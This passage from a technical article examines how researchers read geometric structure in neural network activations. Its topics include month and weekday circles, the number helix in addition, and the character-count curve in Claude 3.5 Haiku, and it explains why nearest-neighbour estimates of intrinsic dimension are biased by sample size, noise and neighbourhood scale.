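where α is the size of the training steps and K is the table of inner products between the inputs, divided by the number of examples. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that shrinks at its own rate. The eigenvalues fall off steeply for typical images, text and sound, so some patterns disappear almost at once and others hardly change. A few components can then describe the whole path, without any randomness in the updates. The dimension also depends on the length of training and on how large the initial weights are compared with the correct ones.

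The common path in predictions is therefore real, but much of it seems to reflect the data and the starting point. A linear model trained on the same data is a useful comparison alongside the random walk because, like the network, it learns.

### Training again inside the subspace

A researcher can learn more than a plot shows by retraining the network with its weights restricted to the subspace of the leading components. If the restricted network learns as well as the original, those directions are sufficient for learning, which explained variance alone cannot show.

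The result of retraining in a subspace depends heavily on where the subspace came from. Principal components fitted to a finished run already contain information about its final weights. Even for a random walk, the subspace of the first 12 components misses the endpoint by only about 13% of the distance from start to finish. Retraining in such a subspace could succeed because the solution is nearly inside it, whether or not the original training depended on those directions.

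A fairer test would fit the components to an early part of training and use them for the rest, so that the subspace is not fitted to the final weights. Training in that subspace should also work better than training in a random subspace of the same dimension. Components from a different random start would be a poor choice, because the pooled weights that Mao and colleagues examined did not share a small subspace. A network might still learn well in its own subspace, but that subspace would be specific to one run.

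## Circles, helices and ripples for ordered concepts

Layers and checkpoints form curves in a PCA plot partly because each row builds on the one before. Days, months and numbers have a natural order, and language models' vectors for them also form curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found days, months and twentieth-century years arranged in order around circles in GPT-2, and days and months in Mistral 7B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and ran PCA on the part of the activations that each group accounted for. The circles usually appeared on PC2 and PC3, because PC1 measured how strongly the group was active.

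### Why unrelated vectors are the wrong comparison

Chance is a poor explanation of the circles, at least for months. If the twelve month vectors were unrelated random vectors of equal length in thousands of dimensions, they would all be about equally far apart, and PCA would find 11 components with about 9% of the variance each. The months would fall around the centre in a random order. There are 11!/2 possible orders, ignoring the starting month and direction, so the calendar order would turn up about once in 20 million tries. For the seven days of the week, the correct order would turn up once in 360.

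But ruling out chance establishes very little, because many arrangements other than a stored circle would also do better than chance. A model could have twelve on/off features, the first on from January to June, the second from February to July, and so on around the year. Like the species around the lake, these features would produce an ordered circle on the first two principal components, which would explain 83% of the variance, although none of the features is a sine or cosine.

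People who see a month circle may conclude any of three things:

- The similarity between two months depends on how far apart they are.
- The model stores sine and cosine coordinates, which together give each month an angle.
- The model computes with those coordinates, for example by turning the angle to add months.

PCA uses only the inner products between vectors, so the plot supports the statement about similarity but leaves the other two open. The difference matters in practice, because GPT-2 has the circles but answers questions about days and months only about as well as guessing would. Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing would give 7 and 12 correct answers.

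### From similarity to shape

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derive what such curves can reveal from an assumption about similarity. They suppose that for nearby values of a concept, such as two dates, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is then

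2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

so a small step in the concept produces a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in activation space. Adding up small steps gives the length of a whole path. Distances measured along the curve therefore match distances in the concept, up to a choice of unit, however much the curve bends.

Modell and colleagues tested this on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole pieces of text, from an OpenAI model. For dates of the year, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. Years in GPT-2 were in the right order but not evenly spaced. Their spacing fitted a logarithmic scale much better, based on log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. The correlation was 0.99, which is a little less impressive than it looks because Modell and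 colleagues tried this scale after the even one had failed.

They also point out that the flat circles for days and months weave up and down in a third component. This is expected if the similarity between two days or months depends on how far apart they are in the cycle, because the components after the first sine and cosine are higher-frequency waves.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the similarity itself to text. They start from word embeddings, an older and simpler technique that gives each word one vector, learned only from which words appear near each other. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the inner product of the two vectors approximates

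log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

provided the vectors have enough dimensions. Suppose this quantity depends only on the interval between two months, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. The principal components of the month vectors are then waves.

In Wikipedia they found that the quantity falls roughly exponentially with the interval, for both months and years. On a ring, this makes the variance of each wave in the nth sine-cosine pair proportional to

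1/(1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the reach of the similarity, measured in half-turns of the ring. With a long reach and many points, the successive pairs explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, the same shares as the successive components of a random walk. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Similarity also falls exponentially along a random walk that has settled under a pull toward a centre, so the predicted curve for history has the same shape as the one for that walk. The predictions agreed with word embeddings, larger text-embedding models and the activations of a language model.

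Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can recover a position from such waves, and that its error shrinks as it uses more components. A probe's success in reading dates or latitudes this way therefore also follows from the similarity, and adds little evidence that the model uses an angle.

The circle doesn't depend on months appearing next to each other. Karkada and colleagues removed every month-month entry from the co-occurrence table of 25,000 words and still recovered the months in order from 1,000-dimensional embeddings. They left out May because it is also a verb. The seasonal information comes from other words. For example, "ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words restored the circle, but adding number words did not.

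Two other papers support a statistical origin. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders on 1.6 million lines or paragraphs, each reduced to a list of which words it contained. According to Karkada and colleagues, these networks also arranged the months in a circle, by doing something close to PCA. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. For major and minor chords, where the symmetries are transposition and inversion, it derives the circle of fifths from music theory.

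This work explains where the similarity comes from, but none of it tested whether changing a model's activations changes its answers. Word embeddings develop month circles without answering questions about the calendar, so a circle can't be evidence of calendar arithmetic without an intervention.

### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues intervened on activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are much better than GPT-2 at the calendar questions. Llama answered 143 of the 144 month questions and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. At the token for the starting day, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle with the days in calendar order. They then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set everything else in the activation to its average.

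In early layers, this shifted the model's output towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did, which shows that the model uses these directions.

The intervention on the fitted circle is weaker evidence that the circular arrangement matters, because the fit was given the calendar order. Seven unrelated vectors, one for each day, span only six dimensions after centring. Five principal components would cover five of those six dimensions, so the fitted map could reproduce about 83% of the variance of a perfect circle even if the data contained no circle. Moving an activation to another day's position on this fitted circle would probably still make it resemble that day most.

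A second version of the experiment answers much of this objection. Engels and colleagues took the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which had no information about the order of the days. A linear map within a plane can only rotate, reflect or stretch the points, so it cannot put shuffled days into order. They scored each intervention by how strongly the model still favored the original answer over the new one, so a negative score means it favored the new answer. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.01, close to the fitted plane's −2.58. At layer 6, the same autoencoder plane scored −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

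Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted smooth curves through the average activations for each weekday, month, letter and age at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, then moved activations along them. Moving from Tuesday to Friday along the curve took the model's answer through Wednesday and Thursday, while moving in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the activation curve also correlated with distances along a matching curve through the model's output probabilities, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

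The output changed as predicted, so the averages do control the answer. But some of the order comes from drawing the curve through the days in calendar order. A curve drawn that way through seven unrelated vectors would also pass through Wednesday and Thursday on the way to Friday. If the vectors were evenly spaced, distances along the curve would also match the number of days. A useful control would be to repeat the measurements with a curve drawn through the days in a scrambled order.

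In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) computed the shortest closed route through the seven average vectors without supplying the calendar order, and found that it visits the days in that order. They then examined whether the stretches between the days represent anything in the model, as they should if the model stores a continuous angle.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation at a steady speed around the ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations in later layers changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Small changes had the least effect near the seven days, both on the ring and in the regions directly inside and outside it, which they call spokes. Moving the activation at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, gave smoother changes, probably because few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

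The space between two days on the circle might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the vector towards Monday and "very late" shifts it towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

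They also tested whether the shift affects the time the model predicts, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the same distance outside the ring, in the direction that separates "early" from "late", changed it by −1.8 or +1.1 hours. So the model represents the time of day in directions outside the ring.

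Prompts that were ambiguous between two days didn't produce activations between those days on the ring either. As a prompt became less definite about which day it meant, its activation moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. Gupta and colleagues therefore interpret the ring as seven separate states arranged in a circle. But their sensitivity measurements partly reflect that the possible output words are separate. Weekdays may also be a special case, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday, so colours would be a harder test of this interpretation.

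### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It could have used the month circle instead, by starting at August's angle and turning half a circle.

They located the addition in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the question. They could change the starting month and the number of months separately before this MLP, but only the result after it. They then copied the result from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, changing only the small set of directions that carried it. If the model had already worked out February as an angle, the copied information should not have distinguished 14 from 2, because both correspond to February. In over 60% of such transfers from month questions, the model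 answered the addition problem with the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month.

The reverse transfer also worked. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. The circle for the answer month became clear at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

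These interventions rule out the twelve-month circle as the place where Llama 3.1 8B does the addition. They don't contradict Engels and colleagues' experiment, because replacing August with another month changes one of the numbers being added. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses the information in a circle without showing much about how it calculates.

Feucht and colleagues did find circles at layer 18, but with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-ten numbers. Probes trained on ordinary addition could steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The steering needed a push ten times as strong as the original signal, so other parts of the activation probably carry the sum as well. In the layer's MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, accounted for most of the computation they traced. These neurons fell into groups that each handled a different period.

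### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found these periods in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, this is a helix: the number goes round a circle while also moving along a line.

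For numbers from 0 to 99, the line and the wave of period 100 vary slowly, and any gradual decline in similarity as numbers get farther apart would produce something like them. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they were cautious about slow waves, and chose 100 partly because people count in base ten. Such a decline would not produce strong waves of period 2, 5 and 10, which mean that similarity rises again between numbers that are both even or share a last digit.

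To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one addition problem and replaced the activation for the first number with a fitted version of another number's. They then measured how much the model's score for the other problem's answer rose:

| Replacement for the activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix with four periods | 7.21 |
| The same circles without the line | 6.83 |
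| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial is a useful comparison because it can closely follow a smooth arc but not rapid waves across 100 numbers. The polynomial achieved 37% of the full effect and the helix 86%, so a smooth arc alone cannot explain the result. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no causal effect, which rules out the possibility that any sufficiently flexible fit would have worked.

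The helix doesn't capture everything about numbers. It did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5.

For addition, they found that a helix for the sum a + b appears at the last token, and that replacing the inputs to the important neurons with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance. They suggest that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate this step. The interventions are therefore evidence that the model stores and uses the wave coordinates, but they don't show exactly how it calculates the sum.

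Waves in number vectors are common, so their presence is weak evidence of arithmetic. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) decoded numbers with sine-based probes across the layers of six models from three families. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found strong waves in transformers, other kinds of language model and classical word embeddings, but only some of these systems also encoded remainders cleanly, such as the remainder after dividing by 10. Removing useful signals from the training data, such as the way numbers occur together with text, made the remainders harder to read, but the waves persisted.

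### A rippled curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The text doesn't state how many characters the current line contains, so the model has to track this count, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

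One study averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages, which formed a twisting curve. Neither result is remarkable for an ordered sequence, since six components capture about 91% of the variance of a long random walk.

The curve also ripples. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those farther apart point in somewhat opposite directions, and those farther apart still become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as the result of fitting many points into few dimensions. Take points around a circle that should each resemble only their closest neighbours. The table of similarities then contains waves of many frequencies at almost equal strength. If only five dimensions are available, the best approximation keeps the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves, which gives a cosine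 similarity of about

(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ)/5

for two points an angle θ apart. This falls from 1 to 0 at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, returns to 0 at 144° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. The ripples appear even though the intended similarity never goes below zero. A simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where neighbours attract and all other points repel, also produced them. So ripples need no special purpose, although Gurnee and colleagues argue that they are the best compromise between saving space and keeping counts distinguishable.

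The evidence that the model uses the curve comes from interventions. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the leading components, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a line with 42 characters and, within the six dimensions, replaced the average vector for that count with the average for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line, as they had predicted. The curve is therefore not an unused by-product, but replacing averages would also work for many other ways of storing a count.

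The model's weights provide more specific evidence about the shape. An attention head compares positions by transforming their vectors and taking inner products. Before the transformation, the vectors for a character count and the same line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In the heads that detect the end of a line, the transformation rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the similarity rises to almost 1. These heads therefore respond when the line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

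Several of these heads use different offsets, and together they distinguish distances that one head would confuse, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model does compute with the coordinates here, because the rotation needs more than one dimension. If the model stored the count along a single dimension, a linear transformation could only stretch or flip it, and the inner product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

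## How nearest-neighbour dimension estimates work and why sample size changes them

The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six principal components to capture 95% of its variance, even though the count alone determines a position on it. Nearest-neighbour estimators are designed to recover that one dimension. They use only the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours, and a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. But those neighbours must be close to the point, which in high dimensions requires far more data than anyone has.

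### Counting points in a growing ball

If the data near a point spread evenly over d independent directions, the number of other points inside a ball of radius r around it grows in proportion to r^d. In five dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 32.

The formal version is the pointwise dimension, which is the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of the logarithm of the share of data within distance r of a point, divided by the logarithm of r. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that the three estimators researchers most often apply to activations are all meant to estimate this quantity. All three rely on the fact that if points fill a d-dimensional ball of radius R evenly, the chance that any one of them lies within r of the centre is (r/R)^d.

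Elena Facco and colleagues introduced the simplest of the three, TwoNN, in 2017. For each data point, measure the distance r_1 to its nearest neighbour and r_2 to its second nearest. Once r_2 is known, the nearest neighbour is just a point placed at random in a ball of that radius, so

P(r_2/r_1 > μ) = μ^(−d)

The logarithm of the ratio then has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate from N points:

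d̂ = N / Σ log(r_2/r_1)

The density of the points cancels out, so it only has to be roughly constant as far as the second neighbour. Facco and colleagues estimated d slightly differently, by sorting the ratios and fitting a straight line through the origin, but the two methods agree in large samples.

For d = 50, the mean log ratio is 0.02, so the second neighbour is typically about 2% farther away than the first. For d = 100, it is 0.01, or about 1%. Any systematic effect that brings the second neighbour 1% closer, relative to the first, will therefore turn an estimate of 50 into 100. Random error is a smaller problem. With N = 10,000 points that meet the assumptions, the standard error is about d/√N, which is 0.5 for 50 dimensions and 1 for 100.

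### Using more neighbours

The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses all the neighbours up to the kth. If T_i is the distance to the ith neighbour, the other k − 1 neighbours are random points in a ball of radius T_k. The value of d that makes their distances most probable is

d̂(x) = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T_1) + log(T_k/T_2) + … + log(T_k/T_{k−1})]

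This is an estimate for the single point x. Its random error is about 24% at k = 20 and 3% at k = 1,000, which is a strong reason to use many neighbours when estimating a separate dimension for each text.

Averaging the single-point estimates gives too high a figure for the whole dataset. Each estimate involves dividing by a noisy number, and small values of that number produce disproportionately large estimates. This inflates the average by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), which doubles it at k = 3 and raises it by 6% at k = 20. In 2005, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed the usual remedy, which is to average the inverses of the estimates and invert the result. With k = 2, this is exactly TwoNN.

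GRIDE, which Francesco Denti and colleagues published in 2022, compares neighbour m with neighbour 2m. (Most papers write k for m. Here k is the rank of the farthest neighbour, so k = 2m.) Inside the ball that reaches neighbour 2m lie 2m − 1 random points, and neighbour m is the middle one. It therefore encloses about half the ball's volume, and the ratio μ of the two distances should be about 2^(1/d). The exact distribution is

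f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(m−1) / [B(m, m) μ^(d(2m−1)+1)]

where B, the beta function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The estimate is the d that fits the observed ratios best. For m = 1 the formula reduces to TwoNN's, and by increasing m a researcher can measure the dimension over larger and larger neighbourhoods without discarding any data.

### Where the data run out

Suppose N points fill a ball of radius R. The expected number within r of the centre is N(r/R)^d, which reaches one when

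r/R = N^(−1/d)

So this is roughly how far away the nearest neighbour is. For 10,000 points:

| True dimension | Distance to nearest neighbour ÷ radius of the data |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

When points are spread uniformly through a 50-dimensional ball, even the nearest neighbours of a point at the centre are most of the way to the edge. Bringing the nearest one to half the radius would take 2^50 points, about a thousand trillion.

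Most points aren't at the centre either. In a 50-dimensional ball, 99.5% of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the radius. A ball drawn around a typical point therefore sticks out into empty space, and a growing part of it does so as r increases. The count rises more slowly than r^50 and the estimate comes out low. The volume of the overlap between the two balls shows by how much. At the typical distance of the nearest neighbours, TwoNN should give approximately:

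| Number of points | True dimension 50 | True dimension 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 38 | 64 |

Increasing the number of points a thousandfold closes only about a third of the gap between the estimate and the true dimension. Estimating a dimension of 50 to within 10% would take around ten trillion points. The error is about as large for data without an edge. On the surface of a sphere, 5,000 points with a true dimension of 50 also give an estimate of about 34, because each point's nearest neighbour is about 60 degrees away around the sphere.

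Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the MLE with k = 20 on points drawn uniformly from balls of many dimensions, using 20 datasets of 5,000 points for each dimension. Both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it increased, and other choices of k did not remove the bias. For TwoNN, the overlap calculation predicts an estimate of about 34 when the true dimension is 50 and about 54 when it is 100.

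In another experiment, Schulte and Rügamer kept the true dimension at 50 and varied the number of coordinates used to represent the data. The estimates hardly changed. So the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama activation do not in themselves make the dimension hard to estimate. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of directions in which the activations actually vary, relative to the logarithm of the sample size.

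Physicists met the same limit with an older measure, the correlation dimension, which is the rate at which the number of pairs closer than r grows with r. A dataset of N points has about N²/2 pairs, of which about (N²/2)(r/R)^d are closer than r. To measure a local growth rate there must be some pairs much closer together than the dataset is wide. If "much closer" means a tenth of the width, N² has to be at least about 10^d. In 1992, Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle accordingly set the largest dimension that the method can establish at

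d_max = 2 log₁₀ N

The highest dimension that can be estimated from small neighbourhoods is 8 with 10,000 points and 12 with a million, and estimating 50 dimensions would require 10^25 points. TwoNN often returns estimates far above this limit because it fits how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, using whatever distances the data contain. These estimates may still be useful for comparisons, but they do not describe small neighbourhoods.

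### A million samples with no plateau

Image-recognition networks provide a real example in which the true dimension is known. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used images with 3,072 pixel values and studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network reached that confidence.

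A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image inside the set of confidently classified images can move slightly in any direction without leaving it. The set therefore has an intrinsic dimension of 3,072. For a standard network, the TwoNN estimate was about 500, which Salvatore and colleagues rightly present as a lower bound. When they repeated the estimate on subsamples drawn from a million images, it rose roughly as the logarithm of the sample size without levelling off.

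A million images of pure noise would give an estimate of about 470. The estimate of 500 is therefore compatible with images that fill every available direction, and it depends at least as much on the sample size as on the set of images. For photographs of a single class, TwoNN gave about 20. The bias is smaller at that level, and a ball with a true dimension of about 25 would give the same estimate from 5,000 points. The true gap in dimension between the photographs and the network's own set is therefore even larger than the difference between the two estimates.

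Salvatore and colleagues also compared networks that differ in how well they resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. The networks kept the same order by estimated dimension at every sample size. This supports the ranking, but the ranking may reflect something other than intrinsic dimension.

The reason is that in very sparse samples the estimate depends on a different property of the data. Take a bell-shaped cloud whose variances along its principal components are λ_1, λ_2 and so on. The squared distances from a typical point to the others average about 2Σλ, with a standard deviation of about √(6Σλ²). The relative spread is

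√(6Σλ²) / (2Σλ) ≈ 1.22/√PR

where PR is the participation ratio. When PR is large, all the distances are nearly equal, the ratio r_2/r_1 is very close to one, and the estimate is high. For a fixed number of points it grows roughly as the square root of PR, so a cloud whose variance is spread over four times as many directions gets about twice the estimate. An estimator designed to measure local dimension is then mostly measuring how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. Two clouds with the same intrinsic dimension can get different estimates for this reason alone.

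### Noise at small scales

Too few points make the estimate too low, but noise makes it too high. Suppose every coordinate of every point has a small independent error with standard deviation σ. Over D coordinates, the errors add about b² = 2Dσ² to the squared distance between any two points. If the true distance is s, the measured distance r satisfies

r² = s² + b²

The added constant brings the ratios of distances closer to one. As long as it is nearly the same for every pair, the estimate becomes

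d̂ ≈ d(1 + b²/s²)

Noise doubles the dimension estimate when it contributes as much to the distance between neighbours as the signal does. Let b be the distance that noise alone would put between two points. If the true distance between neighbours is a third of b, a two-dimensional sheet appears to have 20 dimensions. The noise can have this effect even when it is too small to see in any one coordinate. An error of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates gives b = 0.9.

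Collecting more data makes this worse, because the true neighbours get closer while b stays the same. So if the estimate rises as the sample grows, the earlier samples may have been too small, or the neighbours may now be close enough for noise to dominate.

Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on simulated data of known dimension, with added noise about a third as strong as the signal, and its estimate was far too high. They proposed an alternative that computes a participation ratio inside a small ball around each point and corrects it for noise and for the number of points in the ball. Their estimate approached the true dimension as they shrank the ball to a minimum of four points. In recordings from macaque visual cortex, where the true dimension is unknown, their estimate was also much lower than TwoNN's.

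The noise correction requires two measurements of each input with independent errors, but a language model normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same text. The equivalent of noise in these activations is variation that the researcher doesn't care about, such as the effect of a comma or an unusual spelling. Repeating the measurement cannot separate this from the variation the researcher wants to study.

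### Curvature and clusters at large scales

Using farther neighbours can avoid the noise, but the larger neighbourhood may no longer be flat. The three-turn helix from the first section has a gap of about 1.05 between turns. A neighbourhood smaller than this gap contains one piece of the curve and looks one-dimensional, but a larger one includes parts of the next turn, which raises the estimate. On a sphere, curvature lowers the estimate instead.

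Clusters can cause much larger errors. Imagine groups of 50 points, with the groups ten times farther apart than the points within them. If GRIDE compares the 32nd neighbour with the 64th, the first is in the same group and the second is in another. The ratio of the distances is about 10, and the estimate is

log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.3

whatever the dimension inside the groups. With still larger neighbourhoods, the estimate describes how the groups are arranged. Texts can form such groups for simple reasons, for example when many of them end in the same word.

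### Looking for a plateau

If noise distorts small neighbourhoods and curvature distorts large ones, there may be a range in between where the estimate is stable. Facco and colleagues looked for this range by applying TwoNN to random halves, quarters and smaller fractions of the data, which pushes nearest neighbours farther apart. GRIDE has a similar effect on the full dataset by using more distant neighbours, since the mth neighbour among N points is about as far away as the nearest among N/m.

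Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, followed this procedure carefully. They wanted to know whether the layers with the highest estimated dimension are also the best at predicting brain activity. For each model they ran GRIDE at values of m from 1 to 4,096, plotted the results and picked by eye the value where the curves were flattest. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, wanted a separate estimate for each text, and chose k mainly to make those estimates stable. The choices in recent work differ widely:

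| Study | Points | Neighbours used |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte and Rügamer, language models | 10,000 prompts | Six pairs, from 1st and 2nd to 32nd and 64th, averaged |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10,000 text passages or audio clips | One pair at a time, from 1st and 2nd to 128th and 256th |
| Domenichelli and colleagues | 15,000 reference texts | The nearest 1,000 |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Up to 1,000,000 images | 1st and 2nd |

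A plateau in the estimate is convincing when the dimension is low. In five dimensions, going from the nearest neighbour to the 1,000th makes the neighbourhood about four times as wide, so a constant estimate has held across different scales. In 50 dimensions, the same step widens it by a factor of only 1000^(1/50), or about 1.15. The estimate can look stable there because the neighbourhood has hardly changed.

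Cheng and colleagues checked their choice of m by halving and doubling it, which they describe as a drastic change in neighbourhood size. The layer with the highest estimate moved by no more than four layers in any of nine models. But doubling m widens a neighbourhood by only 3.5% in 20 dimensions and 1.4% in 50. The check shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact value of m, but it gives little evidence about what would happen at a much larger or smaller scale.

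The chosen values of m also varied between models. For the language models, they ranged from 16 for Pythia-6.9B to 128 for Pythia-160M. For two of the three speech models, they were only 1 or 2 and changed partway through the layers. Across training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, they ranged from 16 to 64. Each value is defensible for its own curve, but a difference between two checkpoints could come partly from the change in m. Repeating the comparison with one fixed value would rule this out.

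### One thousand neighbours out of 15,000

Domenichelli and colleagues measured the distances from each of 2,000 texts to a separate, fixed set of reference texts. This has an advantage over the usual practice of using one dataset for both purposes, because adding or removing a text under study does not change the other texts' neighbours. The texts kept nearly the same order from lowest to highest estimated dimension across five different reference sets.

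They also tried reference sets of different sizes. Going from 12,000 to 15,000 texts changed the median estimate by 0.03% at k = 50 and by 2.54% at k = 1,000, which they took as a sign that 15,000 was enough. It may be enough for comparing texts, but these small changes are weaker evidence that the estimate itself has converged, because in 50 dimensions 25% more points bring the neighbours only 0.4% closer. If the change at k = 1,000 continued at the same rate, each doubling of the reference set would change the estimate by a further 8%.

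To calibrate their methods, Domenichelli and colleagues used a bell-shaped cloud with a true dimension of 100 and 15,000 reference points. The MLE was much too low. The distribution of distances in such a cloud implies the following values for a typical point:

| Neighbours used | Approximate MLE |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 34 |

Larger neighbourhoods make the estimate at a single point more precise but also more biased. Domenichelli and colleagues therefore relied mainly on expected simplex skewness, which uses the angles between neighbours as seen from the middle of the neighbourhood. These angles help estimate dimension because random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. Its estimates were too low only in very small neighbourhoods, where a third method's estimates were too high. That method uses the distances between neighbours after projecting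 them onto a sphere.

The test is fair for sample size but not for neighbourhood size. A bell-shaped cloud has no curvature or clusters, so its large neighbourhoods resemble its small ones, and an angle-based method can use 1,000 neighbours without losing accuracy. Activations may have curvature or clusters. The nearest 1,000 of 15,000 texts are a fifteenth of the reference set, and Domenichelli and colleagues warn that a stable estimate is not necessarily local.

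One of their robustness checks suggests that this matters. They predicted each text's estimated dimension from its grammar and vocabulary, and the predictions usually improved as k increased. In the middle of Pythia-6.9B, these features explained 17% of the variance at k = 10 and 52% at k = 3,000. Part of the improvement must come from less noisy estimates. But 3,000 neighbours are a fifth of the reference set, so the estimate may also partly reflect where a text lies in the whole cloud, such as near its edge or middle. Increasing k and N together, with k/N fixed, would help separate these effects, because random error would shrink while the neighbourhoods stayed the same size.

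### Correcting the participation ratio

The participation ratio does not use nearest neighbours, but it is also too low when there are few samples, as the first section described. The cause is simpler than for nearest-neighbour estimates, and there is a good correction.

Suppose the data vary equally in D directions, with variance 1 in each, and a researcher draws N independent samples. In the table of inner products, each of the N diagonal entries compares a sample with itself and is about D. Each of the roughly N² other entries compares two different samples. These average zero, but their squares average D. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the diagonal divided by the sum of all the squared entries:

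(ND)² / (ND² + N²D) = DN/(D + N)

With D = 4,096 and N = 1,000, the participation ratio is about 804, less than a fifth of the true value. With 10,000 samples it would be about 2,906. The images that Salvatore and colleagues sampled had a participation ratio of about 3,060. A million samples with equal variance in all 3,072 directions would give 3,063, so the sample was large enough here, and the participation ratio came much closer to the true value than TwoNN did.

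The bias comes entirely from the term ND² in the denominator, which is the contribution of samples compared with themselves. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over different samples. Leaving aside the subtraction of the mean, the corrected ratio is

average of |x_i|²|x_j|² ÷ average of (x_i · x_j)², for i ≠ j

In the example the numerator is D² and the denominator is D, so the result is 4,096 whatever the number of samples. A sample of 1,000 points can give this estimate even though it spans at most 999 dimensions, because the points form about 500,000 different pairs, and the typical size of the pairs' inner products depends on how many directions the points were drawn from. In this idealised case the random error is well under 1%.

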